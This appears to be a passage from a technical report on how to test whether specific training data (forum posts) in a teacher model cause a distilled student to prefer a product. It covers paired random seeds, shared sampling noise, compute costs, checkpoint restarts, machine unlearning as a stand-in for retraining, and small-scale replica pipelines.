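A tester can also reduce noise by using the same random choices in both arms. In the simplest version, the teachers trained with and without the posts start from the same weights and train on the remaining documents in the same order. If that order happens to favor product X, it does so in both arms, and much of the advantage cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other.

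If single runs have variance σ² and the noise in paired runs has correlation r, the difference within a pair has variance 2σ²(1 − r). At r = 0.8, ten pairs are as informative as 50 unpaired runs in each arm. At r = 0, pairing does not reduce the variance. Pairing does not change the average difference, because the seeds in each arm still come from the usual distribution.

Pairing helps most at the stage that contributes the most noise. In the 4 × 2 × 3 design, the standard error was 1.73 points. Pairing the teachers with r = 0.75 would reduce it to 1.22, while pairing only the students with the same r would reduce it to 1.56.

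Li and colleagues paired their runs. For each seed, the models with and without a passage had the same starting weights and the same batches of eight passages. When they removed a passage, they left its batch with seven so that the passages in later batches would not shift. They also switched off dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, and made the software's computations repeatable. They did not repeat the experiment without pairing, so it is unclear how many runs pairing saved. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used independent seeds and still found the signal, which shows that pairing is not required.

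In their GPT-2 experiment, Vary and colleagues used the same 20 seeds for every subset. A seed that raises every subset's result by the same amount does not change the correlation across subsets, so they removed this shared variation before estimating the noise. The resulting GPT-2 ratio of 0.39 would probably have been higher with independent seeds.

### Sharing the noise when teachers write text

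In hard distillation, the two teachers also sample text. Their samples may be poorly matched even with the same seed, because the match depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. The Gumbel-max trick matches them explicitly by adding the same random noise to both teachers' token scores. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the trick to generate altered versions of student writing.

For every token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to noise, g = −ln(−ln u). It adds g to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its original probability. *Gumbel Machine* records the noise, changes the prompt and reuses the noise with the new probabilities. A tester can do the same but change the teacher instead of the prompt.

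Suppose the sentence again begins "For a small kitchen I would buy". The teacher trained on the posts gives product X 60 percent, product Y 30 percent and a single alternative 10 percent. The teacher trained without them gives 45, 45 and 10 percent. Each option's total is the natural log of its probability plus its noise, and the teacher writes the option with the highest total. If the noise is 0.2 for X, 0.7 for Y and low for the alternative, the totals with the posts are −0.31 for X and −0.50 for Y, so the teacher writes X. Without the posts, the totals are −0.60 and −0.10, so the teacher writes Y. If the noise for X had been 0.9, both teachers would have written X.

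Over many draws, the two teachers write the same token 84 percent of the time with shared noise, compared with 42 percent if they sample independently. No matching method could do better than 85 percent here. With shared noise, the teachers can write different tokens only where training on the posts changed the probabilities.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related property called counterfactual stability, which means that the token changes only if some other token has become more likely relative to the original one. In the kitchen example, a teacher that wrote Y with the posts would still write Y without them, because removing the posts makes Y more likely relative to both other tokens. The paper also shows that storing the noise takes little memory, since the software can save the state of its random number generator and recreate the noise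 later.

A developer who generated the original corpus in the usual way will not have recorded the random noise used in sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a procedure for drawing noise at random from the values that would have made the original model produce the existing text. A tester could use this noise to generate a new corpus paired with the old one, provided the old teacher and its sampling settings are still available. But the old corpus would still be only one sample from one teacher.

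Soft distillation on fixed inputs needs none of this. The teacher samples no text, so σC is zero.

### When pairing breaks down

Two texts generated with the same noise usually diverge. Tang and Yen's opposed teachers would have chosen different tokens at about 2 percent of positions. If paired teachers differed that often, independently at each position, only about 2 percent of their 200-token answers would be identical. After the first difference, the teachers are continuing different sentences. An extra word also shifts everything after it, so the noise that one teacher uses to choose "blender" may be used to choose "the" in the other's answer. Shared noise is therefore most useful for short answers and small changes in the data.

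Two training runs can diverge in the same way. A small early difference changes every later update, and they may end up no more alike than runs with different seeds. The risk is probably greater in long pretraining from scratch than in brief fine-tuning from shared weights. Removing a lot of data also changes the batches. When Li and colleagues removed up to a quarter of a larger training set, they kept the remaining passages in their original order, but these no longer fell into the same batches. Replacing the forum posts one for one avoids this, because every other document stays where it was.

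Filters cause a similar problem for students by changing the order of their training data. If a filter accepts 9,000 answers from one teacher and 8,700 from the other, shuffling both sets with the same seed produces unrelated orders. The tester can instead assign each prompt a fixed random number and sort the answers by it, so that an answer missing from one set doesn't change the order of the rest.

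The tester needs several pairs of teachers, each pair with a different seed, even when the two teachers in a pair share a seed. Some of the random variation comes from the combination of a seed and a dataset, so it differs between the arms and does not cancel. The tester should treat each pair of teachers, with all their corpora and students, as one observation.

The spread of the differences across pairs shows how much noise is left. Suppose that removing the posts lowers the recommendation rate by 9, 15, 11 and 13 points in four pairs. The average drop is 12 points, with a standard error of 1.3 and a 95 percent margin of about 4 points. Suppose also that removing 2,000 random documents with the same four seeds raises the rate by 1 point in the first pair and lowers it by 5, 3 and 1 points in the others. The average drop is then 2 points, with the same margin. Chance could easily produce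 a 2-point drop, but not a 12-point one.

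## What full retraining costs, and what can stand in for a retrained teacher

Pairing the arms reduces the number of runs, but the tester must still train several teachers for each arm. Counting arithmetic operations shows which step uses the most compute, and so which savings are worth pursuing.

### Counting operations

To process one token, a dense language model (one that uses all its parameters every time) does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Generating a token therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter. Training takes about 6, because the software also works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. This gives two rules of thumb:

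training = 6 × parameters × training tokens

generation = 2 × parameters × generated tokens.

The first rule also appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which companies use to work out which parts of the AI Act apply to them.

Suppose a teacher with 7 billion parameters generates a corpus of 10 billion tokens, and a student with 1 billion parameters trains on it once. The forum posts could be in the teacher's pretraining data, which contain 1 trillion tokens, or in a fine-tuning set of 1 billion tokens. If they are in the fine-tuning set, the tester can keep the pretrained teacher and repeat only its fine-tuning. The table gives the number of operations.

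| | Posts in pretraining data | Posts in fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Training one teacher | 4.2 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Generating one corpus | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Training one student | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Two arms, each with 4 teachers, 2 corpora per teacher and 3 students per corpus | 3.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²¹ |

The last row covers 8 teachers, 16 corpora and 48 students. A third arm for the matched control would add another 50%. The European Commission also converts between operations and GPU time, and one of its examples assumes that an H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the two-arm design takes about 190,000 GPU-hours if the posts are in the pretraining data and about 3,100 if they are in the fine-tuning data.

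In the pretraining case, the teachers account for over 98 percent of the operations. Doubling the number of students would add less than 1 percent to the total, but it would do little to reduce the noise that students of the same teacher share. In the fine-tuning case, the teachers account for only 6 percent, generation for 41 percent and the students for 53 percent, so it becomes practical to give every student its own teacher and corpus. Eleven such pipelines per arm would use slightly fewer operations than the design in the table and, with the noise figures invented earlier, would narrow the 95 percent margin from about 4.2 points to 3.3.

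### What the rules leave out

Filtering can greatly increase the compute needed for generation. If a filter keeps one answer in ten, the teacher has to generate 100 billion tokens to produce a corpus of 10 billion. The European Commission counts discarded text for this reason, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. With a one-in-ten filter, the two-arm design in the fine-tuning case would take 2.6 × 10²² operations, about four-fifths of them to generate text that no student is trained on.

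The number of training tokens has to include repeats, so a student that goes through its corpus three times needs three times as much compute as one that goes through it once. The first rule also omits the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text the model is reading. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them, which can raise the 6 to about 8. Companies may leave this recomputation out of the figures they report under the guidelines, but a tester has to include it when estimating the compute needed for retraining.

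The number of operations also predicts running time imperfectly. When a model generates text one token at a time, the chip is often idle while it waits for data from memory, so generation takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations. Soft distillation on fixed inputs needs about as many operations per token as generation does, but the teacher can process all positions in a text at once.

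A developer's published compute figure for a student can badly understate the compute a test needs. Under the guidelines, companies can leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation. The student in the example would count as 2 × 10²⁰ operations under their rules for cumulative compute, including generation if the corpus is private. When the posts are in the pretraining data, rerunning the whole chain once takes over 200 times as many operations.

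The example also assumes less training text than some small models use. Two of the small models in the guidelines were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training eight 7-billion-parameter teachers on that much text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the posts first appeared when the teacher's training was 90 percent complete, the tester could load a checkpoint from just before that point and repeat only the last 10 percent. The two-arm design for the pretraining case would then take about 3.9 × 10²² operations, a ninth as many as with full retraining.

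How much a restart from a checkpoint saves depends on where the posts are in the training order. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so the first post tends to come early. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) calculates that if m records lie at random positions in a single pass over the data, the tester has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, even with a checkpoint immediately before the first record. That is 50 percent for one record, 95.2 percent for 20, and 99.95 percent for 2,000 forum posts. The restart would save about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per teacher, fewer than are needed to train one student.

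Abdullah X also shows that a restart can reproduce a training run exactly. During the original run, the software logged the order of the examples, the seeds and the learning rates. In the rerun, it replaced each removed example with a dummy text that had no effect on the updates, and left everything else in place. In a test that removed a random 5 percent of the examples from a further round of training for Pythia-2.8B, all 2.8 billion parameters matched a separate reference run bit for bit. The rerun took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original 3,183, because a removed example appeared in the third update.

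In the same experiments with the smaller Pythia-160M, closing the gaps left by the removed examples produced a different model from filling them with dummies, although both models had trained on the same remaining text. Either is a legitimate teacher "without the posts". Dummies keep every other document in its original position, which helps to pair the arms. For estimating Δ(R), an average over many runs, this matters more than the exact match. The developer has to keep the log from the start, but for Pythia-2.8B it took up only 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

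Restarted teachers also share everything before the checkpoint. If a tester repeats the last 10 percent of training with four seeds, the four teachers will probably vary less than teachers trained separately from the beginning. The test therefore estimates the effect for teachers with this particular history, which is narrower than Δ(R) but may be enough for a complaint about one particular student.

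### Training in separate parts

Another way to reduce retraining is to build the pipeline so that removing data affects only a small part of it. A method called SISA splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and averages their predictions. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a checkpoint saved before the record entered training.

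If every part of the student learns from the teacher's averaged predictions, as in ordinary distillation, changing one part of the teacher changes the labels for every part of the student, so the whole student has to be retrained. Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, propose PURGE, which assigns each part of the teacher to exactly one part of the student.

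Suppose the teacher has 32 parts and the student has 8, so each student part learns from four teacher parts. PURGE divides each student part's data into four chunks. The first teacher part labels the first chunk, the first two together label the second, and so on, until all four label the last. If the developer removes a record from the third teacher part's training data, they restore the student part to its checkpoint from before the third chunk, replace the labels for the third and fourth chunks, and resume training from there. The other seven student parts don't change.

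With N student parts, c teacher parts for each of them and r checkpointed slices per chunk, the predicted speed-up over retraining the whole student is

N × (6c²r + 6c)/(4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3).

The fraction is never below 1, so the speed-up is at least N. In the example with 8 student parts and one slice per chunk, the speed-up is 8 × 120/90, or about 10.7. Quan and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 32 with 32 teacher parts and 32 student parts on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The PURGE student's accuracy was 97.16 percent, compared with 97.08 percent for a student trained with SISA alone. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, PURGE and SISA were also close, but both reached only 26 to 27 percent accuracy.

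The measured times cover retraining the student, but not retraining the teacher or relabeling the data. In the pretraining example, the student accounts for about 0.1 percent of one pipeline's cost, so making its retraining 32 times faster would barely reduce the total. Any large saving would have to come from splitting the teacher's training data into shards and retraining only on the affected ones. If the 2,000 posts were spread at random over 32 shards, almost certainly every shard would contain some and need retraining. To avoid this, the developer would have to put the whole forum in one shard before anyone made a claim about it.

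A split pipeline may also give a different result from an ordinary one. In PURGE with 32 student parts, the forum's shard can influence only one part. If the posts raised that part's probability of recommending product X by 32 percentage points, the average over all parts would rise by only 1 point. That would be the correct effect for a product built this way, but it would be weak evidence about a student that learned from a single ordinary teacher.

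### Editing the teacher

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. An edited copy of the original teacher could serve as a stand-in teacher, replacing one retrained without the posts. If it were good enough, the tester would need compute only for the corpora and students. In the pretraining case, the compute for the two arms would fall from 3.4 × 10²³ to about 5.1 × 10²¹ operations.

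In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. A model that seems to have forgotten something can often relearn it after a little fine-tuning, which suggests the knowledge was still in its weights. The researchers trained students on edited teachers and compared the students with a model that had never seen the data.

For language, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. For arithmetic, they trained a model with 300 million parameters on English text mixed with all four operations, and an oracle on the same data without multiplication and division.

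Lee and colleagues first trained two students to match each oracle's probabilities, one starting from the model that had learned everything and the other from random weights. Both came to predict almost exactly what the oracle predicted. They then fine-tuned the students and the oracle on the missing material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the fastest relearning. The student that started from the knowledgeable model relearned quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle.

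In a second experiment, they replaced the oracle with edited teachers. They took the models that had learned everything and applied three unlearning methods:

- GradDiff trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material and well on the rest.
- MaxEnt trains it to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees the unwanted material.
- RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on the unwanted material.

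They then trained a new student from random weights on each edited teacher's probabilities, using the original mix of texts. In the relearning test, the edited teachers recovered the unwanted skills quickly, while their students took much longer. Some students came close to the oracle. RMU had the weakest result, in arithmetic, where the edit had also damaged the teacher. The RMU teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen from 87.5 to 62 percent, while the MaxEnt teacher still scored 80 percent.

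Lee and colleagues also tested a variant called UNDO, in which the student starts as a copy of the edited teacher with its weights shrunk and mixed with noise. UNDO matched the oracle's resistance to relearning with 60 to 80 percent of the compute for full retraining. It could not be used to test the forum claim, because that test requires the new student to start from the same model as the original student.

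### What a stand-in has to match

These experiments support the use of a stand-in teacher in one respect. A student that doesn't share weights with its teacher receives only the teacher's outputs. If the edited teacher gave every possible answer to every prompt with the same probability as a retrained teacher, the two would produce equally good corpora for the test, even if the edited teacher's weights still held hidden knowledge. But the first experiment shows that if the student's own starting model has seen the data, matching the retrained teacher's outputs does not remove what is already in the student's weights.

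But slow relearning doesn't show that the edited teachers' outputs matched the oracle's. GradDiff raised the teacher's loss on Korean text from 3.5 to between 31 and 35, depending on the learning rate, while MaxEnt raised it to about 12 and RMU to between 7 and 11. A model trained only on English could match at most one of these results, yet students of all three kinds of teacher relearned Korean more slowly than the teachers did. For the forum claim, the tester needs to know how often a student recommends product X, which depends on what the teacher writes in place of the recommendations it has lost.

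In practice, we can't guarantee that an edited teacher matches a retrained one closely enough to produce a similar student. Suppose each teacher generates a corpus of 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each, and the two teachers differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε per token on average. The divergence between the two corpora is then 2,000,000 × ε. By Pinsker's inequality, the students' average recommendation rates can differ by at most the square root of half that number. To guarantee a difference below 2 percentage points, ε would have to be under 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is far too small to measure in practice. Teachers that differ by much more than this would probably still produce similar students, but only an experiment can show how much more.

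### How close edited models come

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, measured how far the results of unlearning methods are from those of retraining. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on facts about invented authors, then used unlearning to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. They compared the resulting models with models fine-tuned without those authors, using four scores between 0 and 1 for retained knowledge. Averaged over the scores and settings, the gap was 0.071 for NPO, the best of eleven existing methods, and 0.441 for the worst.

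Some methods removed too little, and others went too far because they keep lowering the probability of the unwanted text with no target at which to stop. Raising the learning rate could move the same method from one error to the other. Either error would distort the test. Suppose students recommend product X 40 percent of the time when their teacher was trained on the posts, and would recommend it 28 percent of the time if the teacher were retrained without them. If an overedited teacher avoids the product and its students recommend it 15 percent of the time, the tester will report an effect of 25 percentage points instead of 12.

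Overediting can also do wider damage. *DUET* (2026) describes a student that learned from a teacher edited with gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted text. The student inherited the teacher's loss of general knowledge and did not unlearn the target material well. A tester could partly correct for this by editing another copy of the teacher in the same way to forget 2,000 random documents. Damage common to both edits would then appear in both arms.

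Luong and Chen's own method, SHIFT, does have a target. To build it, SHIFT moves the weights halfway back toward the model as it was before fine-tuning, briefly retrains on the data to be kept, and exaggerates the resulting change in predictions. It then trains the model toward this target, over several rounds. The average gap fell to 0.019. Luong and Chen used one seed for this comparison, so it is unclear whether two separately retrained models would differ by more than that.

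SHIFT needs both the model from before fine-tuning and the retained data. A tester who has both can fine-tune a new teacher. In the worked example, this takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a third of the number needed to generate one corpus. A stand-in would save far more computation if the posts were in the pretraining data, but Luong and Chen say their method does not apply there, since there may be no earlier checkpoint without the unwanted knowledge.

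Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) partly fill that gap in *Revisiting the Past*. They take a checkpoint from before the unwanted documents appeared, fine-tune it on those documents, and subtract the resulting change in weights from the final model. This takes very little compute, and it worked even with checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens before the documents. It can't help when the posts are scattered through pretraining from the start, because then only the very earliest checkpoints predate all of them.

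Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, retrained teacher image generators without pictures of cars and trucks, then distilled students from those teachers. As a shortcut, they also trained students from the original teacher, using a training objective modified to discourage the unwanted pictures. With one type of teacher, the shortcut students scored 3.15 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, and the students of retrained teachers scored 2.82. Only about 1 percent of the shortcut students' pictures were classified as cars, and a similar share as trucks.

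That is encouraging for image quality. But Leonov and colleagues do not report how often the students of retrained teachers produced pictures classified as cars or trucks, which is needed for an attribution test. The correct rate need not be zero, because classifiers make mistakes. Distillation can also change such rates even when nothing is removed. With another type of teacher, ordinary distillation lowered the share of cars from 12.5 to 7.6 percent.

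### Checking the stand-in

Checking that an edited teacher matches a retrained one requires retraining a teacher at least once. If there is only one claim to test, there is then no reason to use the edited teacher, because the tester already has a retrained one. One retrained teacher may not be enough for the check, since the tester has to know how much retrained teachers differ from each other to judge whether the edited one falls within their range. Testers could do some of this checking with smaller models.

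Stand-ins make more sense when there are many similar claims. Suppose a developer wants to test 40 sources in the pretraining data, with four teachers per arm and a shared full-data arm. Retraining for every source would take 164 teachers and about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, including those for generating the corpora and training the students. The developer could instead train four teachers on all the data, edit each of them once for every source, and retrain teachers for only three of the sources as a check. That would require training 16 teachers and take about 8 × 10²³ operations, plus the relatively small number needed for the edits.

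The check should compare the students as well as the teachers. In the experiment with the invented shop Gibble, for example, the teachers rarely advertised it on unfamiliar tasks, but their students did so a third of the time. The three test sources should also resemble the other 37, especially in size and in how much other data repeats their content. An edit that correctly removes the influence of a small, unusual forum may fail for 10,000 product reviews that largely repeat the rest of the web.

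## Small replicas of the pipeline

A tester can also save compute by shrinking the whole pipeline. A small teacher trains on a sample of the original data and generates a synthetic corpus, and an even smaller student trains on that corpus. The tester removes the forum posts from the small teacher's data, repeats every step with several seeds and a matched control, and uses the result to predict the effect at full size.

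The prediction rests on three assumptions:

1. The posts affect a small teacher much as they affect a large one.
2. The small teacher's text carries the effect in the same form.
3. The result doesn't depend much on how far the teacher's abilities exceed the student's.

Researchers have tested the first assumption many times, though mostly with much bigger changes to the data than removing a forum. There is far less evidence on the other two.

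### How data affect small and large models

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained a 760-million-parameter reference model and several smaller language models on each of ten datasets. Six datasets came from particular sources, such as Wikipedia or scientific articles, and data-selection algorithms produced the other four. The researchers measured every model's loss on six test sets, then calculated how well the small models' losses correlated with the reference models' losses across the ten datasets.

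The correlation was generally high even for models trained with 175 times less compute than the reference. With 370 times less compute, it was still high on four test sets but lower on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of questions and answers. These models had only about 13 and 19 times fewer parameters than the reference, respectively, so the results don't cover a replica with a hundredth of the parameters.

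The experiment covers a single training stage, with no teacher or student, and it compares whole datasets. Suppose the large models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 across datasets and a correlation of 0.95 with the small models' losses. Predictions from the small models would still typically be off by 0.5 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.16. If removing 2,000 posts changes the large model's loss by 0.01, a correlation of 0.95 isn't enough to conclude that the small model's loss would move in the same direction.

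Khaddaj and colleagues ran a test closer to the forum case, using photographs. For four test images, they removed various sets of training images, including up to 10 percent of the training set chosen from the images an attribution method ranked most influential. They averaged the results of eight models for each version of the data. Plotted against each other, the results of a small network and one with 64 times as many parameters fell close to a straight line. This is a proper removal test with repeated runs, but it covers only four test images, and 10 percent of the training set is 5,000 photographs.

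Later studies tested whether results from small models can predict which of two datasets is better for larger ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which dataset was better at 1 billion parameters in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One of the datasets was a large collection without its Reddit posts, so a few of the pairs resemble the removal of a forum. But the 80 percent is an average over all pairs, and pairs that differ so little are presumably harder to predict.

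Very small models are less reliable proxies for larger ones. *Olmix* (2026), which compares mixtures of data sources, found a rank correlation of 0.90 between models with 30 million parameters and models with 1 billion, but only 0.73 when the smaller models had 1 million.

Training settings can also change which dataset looks better in a small run. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 on a web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate (the size of each update), and the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. When small and large models were used to rank 23 datasets, the correlation between their rankings was below 0.75 with the small models trained at the usual learning rates, and above 0.92 with them trained at much lower ones.

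They explain this with a single update. If g is the gradient of the training loss, h the gradient of the test loss, H the curvature of the test loss and η the learning rate, the test loss changes by about

−η h·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The first term measures whether the training data move the model in a direction that helps on the test. The second grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the ranking of datasets. For example, if dataset A lowers the loss by 3η − 10η² and dataset B lowers it by 2η − 2η², A is better only when η is below 0.125. At a very low learning rate the first term dominates, and the rankings it gives tend to be similar in small and large models.

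Instead of copying this remedy, a tester should probably run the replica at two or three ordinary learning rates and distrust an effect that changes sign between them. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which dataset is best once developers have tuned the training for it, whereas a chained claim is about one pipeline with given settings. A student trained at a hundredth of the usual learning rate also might not pick up the preference for product X at all.

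### Effects that change with size

Experiments on a small model can rank datasets correctly but still give a badly wrong estimate of an effect's size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect by calculating how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30, while removing individual medical words and word parts was equivalent to a cut of over 7,000 times. Both effects grew with model size, so a small replica would have shown the right direction but much too small an effect.

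They also wanted to test the smaller models on medical exam questions, but even the models trained on unfiltered data were too weak for their scores to show whether filtering had any effect. A replica could fail in the same way if its student can't give sensible shopping advice. Measuring the probability the student gives to product X, instead of counting its recommendations, can help. Magnusson and colleagues found that in small models, the probability of the right answer predicted which dataset was better at least as well as accuracy did. Some of Khaddaj and colleagues' small models did no better than guessing on a test, but their losses still tracked those of the large models.

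Probabilities don't help if the small model has learned nothing from the data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models below a certain size memorized almost none of the biographies, while those just above it got over 60 percent of the facts right. This threshold rose as the biographies' share of the training data fell. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 percent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

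Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by learning general patterns in web text, and only a larger one has capacity left to learn the biographies. The jump also appears in the loss, so it isn't just an effect of counting right and wrong answers. Learning to praise one product should take far less capacity than learning 1.6 million separate facts, so the forum posts may have no such threshold. But a tester who finds no effect in a small replica can't rule out a threshold.

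More gradual changes can be predictable. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a formula only to small models and used it to predict the best mixture of data sources for a model with 700 million parameters. At that size, the predicted mixture did better than the mixture that was best for a model with 200 million parameters.

### What a small teacher can write

The replica's teacher also has to write a usable corpus. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of five sizes rewrite web pages as math problems, then trained students of four sizes on a mixture of those problems and ordinary web text. Every student did worst with text from the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters. The largest student's average benchmark score was 14.4 with that text, 16.9 with text from a 1-billion-parameter model, and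 16.7 with text from a 27-billion-parameter model.

This suggests that a replica's teacher needs roughly a billion parameters, but the threshold depends on the task. With a more complicated rewriting prompt, Niklaus and colleagues still saw an improvement between 1 and 4 billion parameters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), text from a model with 8 billion parameters was consistently better than text from one with 3 billion, but 70 billion brought no further gain. *BeyondWeb* (2025) points out that rewriting is much more constrained than open-ended writing, where the teacher has to supply the knowledge itself. Shopping advice is closer to open-ended writing.

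These studies measured how useful the text was for training, but two teachers could write equally useful text while only one passed on what it had learned from the forum. Filters add another difference between the replica and the full pipeline. If a correctness check accepts 60 percent of the large teacher's answers but 5 percent of the small one's, the replica's corpus will consist mostly of answers to easy questions. The posts' effect may then disappear from the replica because the small teacher rarely answers harder shopping questions correctly.

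Different models' text can also transmit the effect in different ways. In one of their experiments with number sequences, Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. With versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on the artificial sequences acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference they would have acquired from the teacher's own sequences. With four OLMo models of 1 billion parameters, the range was 5 to 36 percent. The models differ in family as well as size, so size may not be the reason. A filter that disrupted the order of the numbers could therefore block most of the effect with the OLMo models but little of it with Pythia-160M.

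It is also not enough to check that the small teacher has the preference. Tang and colleagues built teachers from copies of Pythia-160M saved at different points in its pretraining. Teachers built from early copies already preferred the animal almost every time, but they passed on little of the preference through numbers. Transmission rose sharply only with copies saved later in pretraining.

### The gap between teacher and student

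Shrinking both models by the same factor preserves the ratio of their sizes, but not necessarily the difference in their abilities. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on the probabilities of 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained on the most text, one the same size as the student raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3 percent, while one with 8 billion parameters raised it by 2.8 percent. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calls this a capacity gap, in which a more capable teacher makes the student worse beyond some point. That point depends on the ratio of the teacher's loss to the loss the student would reach without a teacher. Preserving this ratio of losses in the replica is probably better than preserving the ratio of parameters.

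The capacity gap between teacher and student doesn't always matter. For students that learn from written reasoning, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the gap's effect varied between tasks, and that a much stronger teacher was usually still the better choice.

Lu and Liu also combined training on the teacher's probabilities with ordinary training on the original text, and chose the best weighting for each teacher. The weakest teachers usually worked best with a weight of 0.2, and the strongest often with 0.8. A tester who tunes this weight at every size would change how closely the student follows its teacher, and might mistake the result for an effect of scale.

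These results all concern general performance, and the only evidence here on how a specific preference passes between models of different sizes comes from Tang and colleagues. In their experiments with teachers' probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. With number sequences, the preference passed in both directions between Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters, but weakly. Only 18 percent of the students ended up above every control, and the typical increase among those was 1.9 percentage points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models. Both findings can be right if transfer through numbers between different models is weak enough for an experiment to miss.

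A result from Tang and colleagues suggests a way to test the assumption. When they paired teachers and students from different points in pretraining, they could describe the transfer as a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor, with a correction for how close the two points were. This formula explained 90 to 97 percent of the variation in held-out pairs. If model size works the same way, results from a few pairs of mixed sizes would predict the rest. Suppose the posts' effect is 2 points when both models are small, and 3 points when only the teacher or only the student is larger. The effect with both larger should then be 3 × 3/2 = 4.5 points. If it is far from that, the effect depends on the particular combination of teacher and student, and shrinking both together is riskier.

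### Running the whole chain at several sizes

Experiments on small models alone can't show that their results hold for large ones. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, stress that researchers have to check this with further experiments at a larger scale. In a sound design, researchers therefore run the full pipeline at three or more sizes, predict the effect at the next size, and test the prediction.

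Suppose the real pipeline has a teacher with 28 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The tester builds replicas whose teachers have 0.9, 1.8 and 3.5 billion parameters, with students a seventh as large, and reserves a pipeline with a 7-billion-parameter teacher for the test. All the models should belong to the original families, because different families memorize different examples. The prompts and filtering rule stay the same, and the training data shrinks in proportion to the models.

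The tester then has to decide how many posts to include. The smallest replica uses 1/32 of the data, so keeping the posts' share constant would leave about 63 of the 2,000. Given Gu and colleagues' results, a small model might learn nothing from so few. Keeping all 2,000 would make their share 32 times as large as in the real data and could exaggerate the effect. Running one replica size both ways would show how much the choice matters. If the tester keeps 63, each seed should get a different random selection so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual posts.

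Moving the posts from pretraining to a short round of fine-tuning would take less compute, but it changes what the test measures. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate how much a model reveals about its training data. Fine-tuning usually repeats the data several times, while a model often forgets examples it saw once, early in pretraining.

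At each size, the tester measures how much less often students recommend product X when the posts are removed than when random documents are removed. Suppose the effects at the three smaller sizes are 2, 4 and 6 points, each with a standard error of 1 point. Plotted with one step per doubling in size, they lie on a straight line that reaches 8 points at the next size. The standard error of the comparison, including noise in the three earlier results and the new one, is √(1/3 + 2²/2 + 1) = 1.8 points. The tester therefore writes down in advance that the new effect should be between 4.4 and 11.6 points.

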